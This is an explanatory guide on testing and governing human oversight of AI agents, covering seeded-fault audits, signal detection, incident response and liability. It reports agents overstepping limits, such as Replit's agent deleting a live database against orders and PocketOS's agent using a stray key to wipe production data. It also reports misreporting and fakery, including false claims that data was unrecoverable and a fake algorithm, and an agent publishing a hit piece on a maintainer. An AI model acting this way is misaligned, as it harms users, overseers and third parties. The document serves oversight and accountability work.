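Here *p* is the share she caught, *n* is the number of seeded faults, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval.

| Faults caught | Score | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |

An owner who catches 18 of 20 faults in a test might have a true miss rate of 30%, or only 3%. The test also can't show that she is better than a colleague who caught 16.

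Even an owner who catches every fault in a test may miss others later. If her true miss rate is *m*, her chance of catching all *n* faults is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *m* is about 3/*n*, so a perfect score is still consistent with a miss rate of up to roughly 3/*n*, or about 15 per cent after 20 faults.

These figures apply only to faults like the ones in the test. Suppose only four of the twenty faults are forged bank accounts and she catches all four. Her miss rate for forged accounts could still be 53 per cent, using the full formula because the 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for such a small number. The auditor should therefore plant more of the faults that would cost the most, even if they are rare in practice.

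Judging a person takes more data than most companies will have. Buser and colleagues examined about 1.2 million projected threats and 728 screeners. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. Scores reached a reliability of 0.7 after about 100 threats per screener if the test was hard enough. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a result has consequences for the person.

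They found that reliability changed with the length of the test as a standard formula predicts. If a test has reliability *r*, one that is *k* times as long has reliability

*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

By this formula, a test with 20 threats would have a reliability of about 0.32, and a reliability of 0.8 would take about 170 threats. Invoice checkers may differ from one another more or less than screeners do, so these numbers are only a guide. But an employer would be unwise to discipline the manager over a test of 20 faults. The employer could reasonably narrow the agent's permissions on the same evidence, since that doesn't require deciding whether she is to blame.

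### Telling good from bad, and being ready to refuse

A detection rate alone can mislead, because an overseer can raise hers by rejecting more of the agent's actions, whether or not they are faulty. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing oversight with signal detection theory, which measures an overseer's ability to spot a fault (*d′*) separately from her readiness to report one (*c*).

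For approval requests, a hit is refusing an unsafe request, and a false alarm is refusing a legitimate one. A *d′* of 0 means the owner can't tell the two apart, and higher values mean she distinguishes them better. A positive *c* means she leans towards approving requests, and a negative *c* means she leans towards refusing them.

Hossain and colleagues published the approval rates for the four screens in their study, which are enough to calculate both *d′* and *c*. With the short description, people refused 45.0 per cent of unsafe requests and 8.3 per cent of legitimate ones. The corresponding z values are −0.13 and −1.38. The difference between them gives a *d′* of about 1.3, and their average with the sign reversed gives a *c* of about 0.75.

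| Screen | Unsafe requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 0.75 |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| Instruction and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 0.35 |
| Same facts, connected | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 0.19 |

People with better screens seem to have become better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones, and also more willing to refuse. If they had only become more willing to refuse, *d′* would have stayed at 1.3, and refusing 75.8 per cent of unsafe requests would have meant refusing about 29 per cent of legitimate ones. They refused only 14.2 per cent of legitimate requests. The gain in *d′* is uncertain, though, because with 120 decisions of each kind per screen, the difference of 0.5 between the top and bottom rows has a margin of error of about the same size.

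The two values call for different remedies. If the manager's *d′* is low, she may need better documents on her screen, more practice or a colleague who knows the subject. If her *d′* is good but her *c* is high, she can see that a payment looks wrong and approves it anyway. Her employer should then ask what discourages her from refusing, such as a long form or a complaint from her boss. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* applied the same theory to people who checked information that an AI had extracted, and found that the information they received beforehand and the design of the display affected how well they detected errors.

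The right amount of caution depends on how common faults are and what each kind of mistake costs. Under the theory's usual assumptions, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

best *c* = ln[(sound requests ÷ faulty requests) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)] ÷ *d′*

Suppose one request in 1,000 is a forgery, a needless hold costs £20, a missed forgery costs £60,000 and the owner's *d′* is 1.8. The best *c* is then about −0.6. She would catch roughly 93 per cent of the forgeries but also hold 39 per cent of sound payments. An employer who criticised her for these false alarms would push her towards a more expensive result. If forgeries were ten times rarer, the best *c* would be about 0.7, and she should hold far fewer payments.

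A perfect score needs a small correction, because z is infinite at 0 and 100 per cent. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number refused and 1 to the total, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21.

### Should organisations have to prove that oversight works?

The EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems but doesn't specify how to test it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two extremes. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has heard about automation bias, has been trained and has a stop button. The other extreme is an empirical test, in which the auditor observes overseers at work for a set time and records whether they detect bad output, intervene when necessary and override the system correctly.

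Checklists are easy to use, but the finance manager could satisfy every item and still approve a forged invoice. Auditors could also keep adding items indefinitely, such as required skills or limits on shift length. Testing measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it takes expertise that many companies lack, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. It is also unclear when to repeat a test, for example after an update or a change of staff.

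Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining checklists with testing, perhaps by testing only when a checklist gives an unclear result. This could miss the worst cases, because a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. A better rule would be to test whenever the owner is the last protection against serious harm. Langer, Lazar and Baum also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could always claim afterwards that its approach was the best possible.

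In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) proposes presuming that human oversight does not work until evidence shows that it does. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all, support its proposed form of oversight with evidence, and submit both to democratic review. It would then have to keep monitoring the results. Records of training or of how often people override the algorithm would not be enough. Without these requirements, Green argues, vendors and agencies can use the human overseer to avoid accountability for harm the algorithm causes.

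The EDPS (2025), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, says that merely including a human is unlikely to stop a system from producing harmful outcomes. Walter (2023) would use human monitors only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine called for the AI Act to require oversight tests.

The burden of proof matters most when a test is inconclusive, as small tests usually are. Suppose the company wants an owner who catches at least 80 per cent of serious faults, and it tests her on 20. If she catches 12 or fewer, the whole confidence interval for her catch rate is below 80 per cent. The whole interval is above 80 per cent only if she catches all 20. If she catches 13 to 19, a company that presumes oversight works would let the agent pay suppliers, while one that followed Green would keep it drafting until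 there was more evidence.

Green wrote about governments, and the public doesn't vote on a private company's invoice agent. The company could still require its internal auditor to see test results before the agent gets permission to pay invoices. Few organisations seem to do even this. Pistillo and colleagues report that leading AI companies have had outsiders test their automated monitors with planted failures, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

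#### Cost, artificial tests and rare harms

Companies, particularly small ones, could fairly object to the cost. But the vendor could supply one set of seeded faults to many customers, as AESIA's division of the work implies, and a company needn't test the agent's owner on actions that software already blocks or that anyone can undo. Testing might also hold the agent to a standard that nobody applied to the clerks who paid invoices before it. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible definitions of success. Oversight could count as successful if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do at least as well as the person alone. In the heart-sound study, participants didn't meet the first definition even while the AI was working well, scoring 81 per cent against the AI's 90. The invoices that the manager's team processes by hand every Friday would give her employer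 a baseline for the second.

Tests are also artificial. Dhanorkar and colleagues complain that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures, which disconnects research from practice. Evidence from airports is somewhat reassuring, because screeners who detected more of the projected weapons were also better at detecting real prohibited items in smuggling tests, even though many of the projected images looked unrealistic. But an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found only a modest correlation (0.31) in one set of data and none in another. Smuggling tests also don't involve real attackers, so nobody has shown how well the scores predict the detection of real attackers.

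Oversight of rare harms is the hardest to measure, because the manager may see only one real forgery in two years and no practical test can establish a miss rate of one in a thousand. Records of real faults provide some further evidence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that companies record whether each defect in an AI's work was found during review, after review but before use, or later. For payments, the last category would cover errors found after the money had gone. Such a record omits errors that nobody has found, so a clerk should also recheck a random sample of the payments the manager approved.

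In some jobs, people disagree about what counts as a fault. Langer, Baum and Schlicker argue that signal detection theory can cover unfair output as well as inaccurate output, but only after somebody chooses a standard of fairness. If the agent recommends which contractors to drop, the company has to settle that standard before it can say whether the manager missed an unfair recommendation.

### When to narrow permissions or change the owner

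Catching a fault helps only if the owner acts in time. Pistillo and colleagues propose adding up the time from an agent's action to the alert, from the alert to human review, and from review to the fix. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company did not stop the run until 2.5 hours after that.

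The limits below are examples for an employer that wants its owner to catch at least 80 per cent of serious faults.

| Measure | Result that calls for action | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Latest 20 seeded faults | She catches 12 or fewer | The agent returns to drafting matches |
| Seeded requests for forbidden actions | She approves any | Software blocks the action and nobody gets a prompt |
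| Sound requests that look odd | She refuses more than 8 of 20 | A better screen, or a specialist for that kind of invoice |
| Slow decline in test batches | She hasn't paused the agent by the third batch | Smaller batches and a lower daily limit |
| Time from a seeded fault to a hold | The hold comes after the bank run | A longer delay before payment |
| Real faults | The company finds more after payment than before | No unsupervised payments of that kind |

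None of these results alone justifies replacing the manager. Her employer should first give the same requests to two or three colleagues who know accounts, with the same screen and the same time. If they catch faults that she still misses after more practice, the agent needs another owner. If they miss those faults too, a replacement would as well, and her employer should take the permission away from the agent.

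## Stopping an agent that does harm, and who answers for it

Even an owner who does well in every test may find a fault that has already cost somebody money. Suppose that at 4:40 one afternoon, twenty minutes before the bank's payment run, the finance manager notices that the agent has queued nine payments of £950 to a supplier that has delivered nothing this month. The bank's records show that nine more went out yesterday. Each payment was under her £1,000 threshold, and each day's total was under the £10,000 limit.

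### The first hours

1. Hold the payment queue, since disabling the agent won't stop it, then disable the agent.
2. Cancel the agent's tokens and keys, and any other key it could have read.
3. Copy the logs, the agent's instructions and its memory to a place the agent can't reach.
4. Work out from those records, and from the bank's, what the agent did.
5. Repair the damage, starting with whatever gets harder by the hour, such as recalling yesterday's transfers.
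6. Report it to the people who need to know.
7. Decide whether the agent restarts, and with which permissions.

Published advice differs on whether to stop the harm or secure the evidence first. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends making forensic copies before containment. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre puts stopping ongoing harm first and wants containment to be reversible. For an agent that moves money, stopping the harm should come first. This need not destroy any evidence, because disabling an agent leaves its records in place, but more drastic measures can erase them. The framework's containment options include resetting a system's memory and purging its conversation history, which could erase the best clue to why the agent trusted this supplier. A technician should copy the memory and conversation history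 beforehand.

A model may produce different output from identical input, so running the same invoices again cannot replace lost logs. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore advises keeping the raw output, the instructions and the logs of every outside system the agent used.

The manager can ask the agent what happened to get ideas about where to look, but should check its answer against the bank's list of transfers. Agents sometimes misreport their work, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that one may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down.

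Repairing harm includes finding people who don't know that an agent harmed them. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back. That customer had no reason to suspect an agent, so only the user or the gym could have repaired the harm.

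Some reports have legal deadlines. If the agent leaked personal data, for example, the employer generally has 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach to notify the data protection authority under the GDPR. The manager doesn't need to work out which laws apply, but she should write down when she first suspected a problem and tell the company's lawyers the same day.

The Coalition for Secure AI's sample chart of responsibilities makes an "incident commander" accountable for taking a model offline and an engineer responsible for doing it. The chart has no column for a business owner. If a company copied the chart unchanged, the manager could be left waiting for somebody to declare an incident as five o'clock approached, even if the company had authorised her to stop the agent herself.

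Before restarting the agent, the team should run the eighteen invoices through a test copy to see whether it queues them again. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency expects government bodies to be able to restore an agent's last known safe state. Restoring an earlier version helps if a recent update caused the fault, but if the agent never checked deliveries properly, the earlier version will have the same defect.

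### Replit: a deleted database and a false report

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. After about nine days, the agent deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. By SaaStr's account, Lemkin had told it eleven times in capital letters to leave the code alone. The agent then claimed that nobody could recover the data, but Lemkin recovered it himself, according to Fortune (2025). The Stack quotes Replit documentation describing a rollback that covered database changes.

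Lemkin had already seen warning signs. Gizmodo reports that the agent had built a fake algorithm to make the app seem to work, and on the seventh day admitted to being "lazy and deceptive". He did not know that the test version of his app used the same database as the live one. SaaStr concedes that this had never occurred to him.

The best time to intervene was therefore that seventh day. Lemkin knew by then that the agent ignored instructions, and his freeze was only another instruction. SaaStr says Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. He could still have stopped giving the agent work and saved a separate copy of the data. Once the agent issued the delete command, he could only repair the damage, and he did well to try a recovery the agent had told him was impossible.

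Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr doubts this mode would enforce a freeze. The separation was the more important change, and only Replit could make it for all its customers.

### PocketOS: nine seconds

A second deletion left even less time to react. Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes booking software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane describes how a coding agent was doing a routine job in a test environment in April 2026 when a login failed. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a key, found one in an unrelated file and sent a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The live database was gone nine seconds later.

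Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could delete data. He blames Railway, which he says gave every key full powers. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Keys with narrower powers existed, but the process for creating a key didn't make the choice obvious, and the easiest route produced one with access to the whole account.

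In either account, Crane's last real chance to prevent the deletion came when he created or stored the key, days or months earlier, because nobody can review and veto an action in nine seconds. Requiring confirmation for deletions would have helped, as would keeping a backup with another company. Railway has since made such deletions reversible for 48 hours.

The harm soon reached people who had never heard of the agent. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the full database.

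When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, though Crane treats it as a confession. A language model can write a plausible explanation for almost anything, and apologetic wording doesn't make the explanation more accurate. Replit's agent also told Lemkin it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. In Crane's case, an investigator can rely instead on the deletion command and the list of the key's permissions.

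### MJ Rathbun: an operator who barely looked

Lemkin and Crane were paying attention, but each lacked one crucial fact. The person behind an agent called MJ Rathbun seems to have made little effort to watch it. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting software matplotlib, rejected code that the agent had submitted. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

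The operator later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh's report of their statement, in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), lets readers reconstruct what the operator could have done and when. The timing of the attack comes from activity data in his post of the same title on his own blog, The Shamblog.

| Moment | What the operator could see | What the operator could have done |
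|---|---|---|
| Setting up the agent | Its written personality, which the agent could edit | Require approval before it published anything about a person |
| The agent reports comments on its code | The comments | Answer them; the usual reply was "you respond, dont ask me" |
| The attack appears, 8 hours into 59 hours of continuous activity | The agent's blog, which the operator used to follow its work | Remove the post and stop the agent |
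| The next six days | The public reaction | The same, but the agent kept running |

The operator had a working stop control throughout. They had also isolated the agent on its own machine with its own accounts, which protected their personal data but not the strangers it dealt with. They gave up their only routine warning when they told the agent not to ask them questions.

All this depends on an anonymous statement that nobody can verify. Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. If the operator ordered the attack, it was ordinary harassment carried out with a new tool, and better oversight would not have prevented it.

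### The moral crumple zone

If Crane had made a junior developer the named owner of his coding agent, the developer would have been easy to blame for the deletion, although nobody at the company knew what the key could do. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this position the "moral crumple zone" and developed the idea in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, whereas a person in this position protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

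One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. When a light in the control room went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the control system had sent the valve a signal to close. They cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Much of the blame fell on the operators, though they had not designed the misleading light.

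Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. Public discussion focused on their mistakes. Elish draws attention to the automation, which had given them little chance to practise and then returned control to them at a confusing moment.

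People in a crumple zone are sometimes partly to blame. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver, according to the police, was watching a television programme on a phone. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver had failed to watch the road, but Uber had chosen to leave one person alone in the car with a monotonous job.

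The finance manager's share of the blame for the eighteen payments depends on similar details. If her screen showed only "matched" and someone refused her request for delivery records, most of the fault lies with that person. But she chose the £1,000 threshold herself and owes an explanation for that choice.

### Why a name can still be worth having

Shambaugh's experience is the best argument for naming a human owner anyway. He had nobody to complain to, so he spent hours that day writing a public reply to protect his reputation. Most people would not have had the time or technical knowledge to do this.

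Shambaugh contrasts this with what happened when the news site Ars Technica covered his story and published quotations that an AI had invented. The site admitted the error, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. More than 1,300 readers commented, knowing whom to hold to account. A correction depends on someone who can make it and has a reputation to lose, so he wants rules that make agents traceable to their operators.

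The operator could have deleted the post, closed the agent's accounts or switched the agent off. The agent understated these powers in a later comment, where it objected that an operator can't discipline it as a boss disciplines an employee and can only add a note to its instructions.

Being named may also give the owner a reason to care, though experiments on accountability have had mixed results. Even if it doesn't, victims benefit as long as the named person answers messages and has the power to act on them.

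An employer can keep this benefit without creating a crumple zone if it separates responding to the harm from taking the blame for it. The manager should respond, explain and arrange the repair at once, whoever was at fault. The employer can decide who was to blame later, when it has the records. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends "blameless" reviews after an incident. If reviewers are looking for a culprit, the manager has a motive to be vague about when she first noticed the payments, which the company needs to know.

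### Is anyone responsible?

In some cases the records may show that nobody did anything clearly wrong. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that this problem is inherent in machines that learn. In his view, it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning in use comes to follow rules that no human wrote, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control it. Some of the harm it does is therefore no person's responsibility. Matthias thought society had to give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

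MJ Rathbun nearly fits his description. The agent could rewrite its own personality file, and its operator claims not to know when the line "Don't stand down" was added.

One reply is that the owner is responsible because she chose to use an unpredictable machine. A dog's owner can't predict each bite but knows that dogs bite. Similarly, Crane could not have foreseen what happened in those nine seconds, but could have foreseen that an agent might use a powerful key it found. This reply covers many cases, but it is less convincing when the owner took every sensible precaution and the harm was a freak accident, because she seems no more blameworthy than other careful owners whose agents happened to cause no harm.

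In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm compares such machines to subordinates. They pursue goals set by people, under the supervision of people who can stop or change them, so responsibility lies mainly with the supervisors. The comparison fits the finance manager if she has a working stop control, but not an employee whom the software recorded as sponsor.

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) that a person of high enough standing could agree in advance to accept responsibility, even for actions they did not cause. This is close to what a company does when it names an owner. But the proposal depends on free consent from someone senior enough to refuse, and a manager who fears losing her job does not consent freely. Her agreement also wouldn't give her more control over the agent.

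John Danaher argued in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that people want to punish somebody after a serious harm, and may pick a scapegoat if nobody deserves punishment. An owner named in a register is an easy scapegoat. An honest investigation must therefore be able to conclude that no individual was to blame and that the company should pay.

### The organisation usually pays

Courts can decide who is liable without settling the philosophical questions about responsibility. The law on AI agents is still developing, but Baker McKenzie expects US courts and regulators to generally hold the people and organisations behind them responsible. An employer is often liable for what its staff do within the scope of their jobs, and a court could apply similar reasoning to an agent that acts within the permissions a company gave it.

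Frankfurt Kurnit, another law firm, cites a Canadian case in which an airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for what appeared on its own website. By the same reasoning, if the invoice agent promised a supplier early payment by email, the employer could not expect to avoid liability by arguing that no human wrote the email.

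Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. An employer sued over its agent could still try to show that something else caused the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it or that the supplier was partly at fault. The person suing still has to prove the rest of the case.

The vendor can also be liable. In a case against Workday, which sells software that screens job applicants, a US court allowed discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Contracts can divide the cost of such claims between vendor and customer, but they don't bind the people harmed.

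Frankfurt Kurnit expects vendors to protect themselves by making human oversight a condition of the contract. Under such a contract, if the finance manager had confirmed payments without opening any documents, the vendor might argue that her employer had broken the contract and must bear the whole loss. Her employer should tell her if its cover depends on her oversight.

### Reasonable steps in UK finance

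UK financial services have a stricter system, under which regulators can hold senior managers personally accountable. *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability* (Noon, 2026) describes how the regulators asked whether AI needed a separate responsible manager. Most feedback opposed the idea, and the regulators confirmed instead that whoever is already accountable for a business area is accountable for the AI used in it. A head of retail lending therefore answers for a lending agent without signing anything new.

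Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the regulator must prove that the firm broke a rule in the manager's area and that the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it. Although the burden of proof is formally the regulator's, Noon warns that managers must be able to show that they took reasonable steps, and in practice a manager with no records will struggle.

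Regulators can hold both a company and one of its executives responsible for a technology failure. In 2018 TSB, a bank, moved its customers to a new computer system that failed badly. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and in 2023 one of them also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had not questioned the supplier's assurances enough to make sure that it was ready. An executive who relies on a vendor's statement that its agent is safe could make the same mistake.

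Noon's advice suggests that evidence of oversight would include a list of AI systems with an accountable person for each, and regular reviews with substantive minutes. An AI update at the end of a meeting with no real discussion mostly shows that the company scheduled oversight but didn't carry it out. Results from seeded faults and shutdown drills would be better evidence, especially if somebody acted on them.

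If the finance manager worked at a bank, the chief financial officer would probably be the person most exposed under this regime. He would need to show that he had chosen a capable owner for the agent, given her time and authority, and responded when she reported problems. He would remain accountable even after delegating the work to her.

### What the owner risks personally

| Consequence | For the employer | For the named owner |
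|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Usually pays the person harmed | Someone could sue her for her own negligence, but the employer is a richer target |
| Regulatory penalty | The usual target | Possible where rules apply to individuals, as in UK finance |
| Criminal charges | Possible in some cases | Possible if she took part knowingly or was seriously negligent |
| Employment | Has to replace her if she leaves | A warning, a lost bonus or dismissal |

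Most owners outside finance are more likely to lose their jobs than to be sued. An employer can discipline someone much faster than a court can decide who was at fault, and often with less evidence.

An employer that pays compensation may be able to recover it from the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords allowed this against a lorry driver who had negligently injured a colleague. British insurers later agreed not to pursue such claims in ordinary cases. California law, by contrast, generally requires employers to cover losses that employees incur in doing their jobs. The finance manager should therefore ask for a written promise that her employer will cover claims arising from her honest work as owner, including her legal costs, and check whether its insurance covers her.

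### When to refuse or give up the role

A named owner should refuse the role if she can't stop the agent without asking permission, can't see records that the agent didn't write, or has no time to read them. Any one of these would put her in a "moral crumple zone", where she takes the blame for harm she had little power to prevent.

Conditions can also get worse after she accepts. She should be ready to resign as owner if her employer:

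- restarts the agent after an incident although she objects
- leaves a permission in place after tests have shown that she misses the faults it allows
- gives her more agents than she has time to review
- criticises her for stopping the agent on reasonable suspicion

Before resigning, the owner should usually ask for the agent to go back to drafting matches, which would make most of these problems tolerable, and set a date for an answer. She might reasonably stay if the remaining risk is small, the company can undo any damage and a senior executive accepts the risk in writing. An executive's signature is not enough if the agent could seriously hurt people outside the company, because those people have not accepted the risk.

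If she resigns, she should do so in a dated letter that lists what was missing and asks the company to disable the agent until somebody else accepts the role. The letter will show what she told her employer and when, which could matter to a court or a regulator, but it won't excuse decisions she made as owner or faults she knew about and didn't report. She should then check that the register no longer lists her as the sponsor, because otherwise the agent's warnings could keep going to someone who has stopped reading them.
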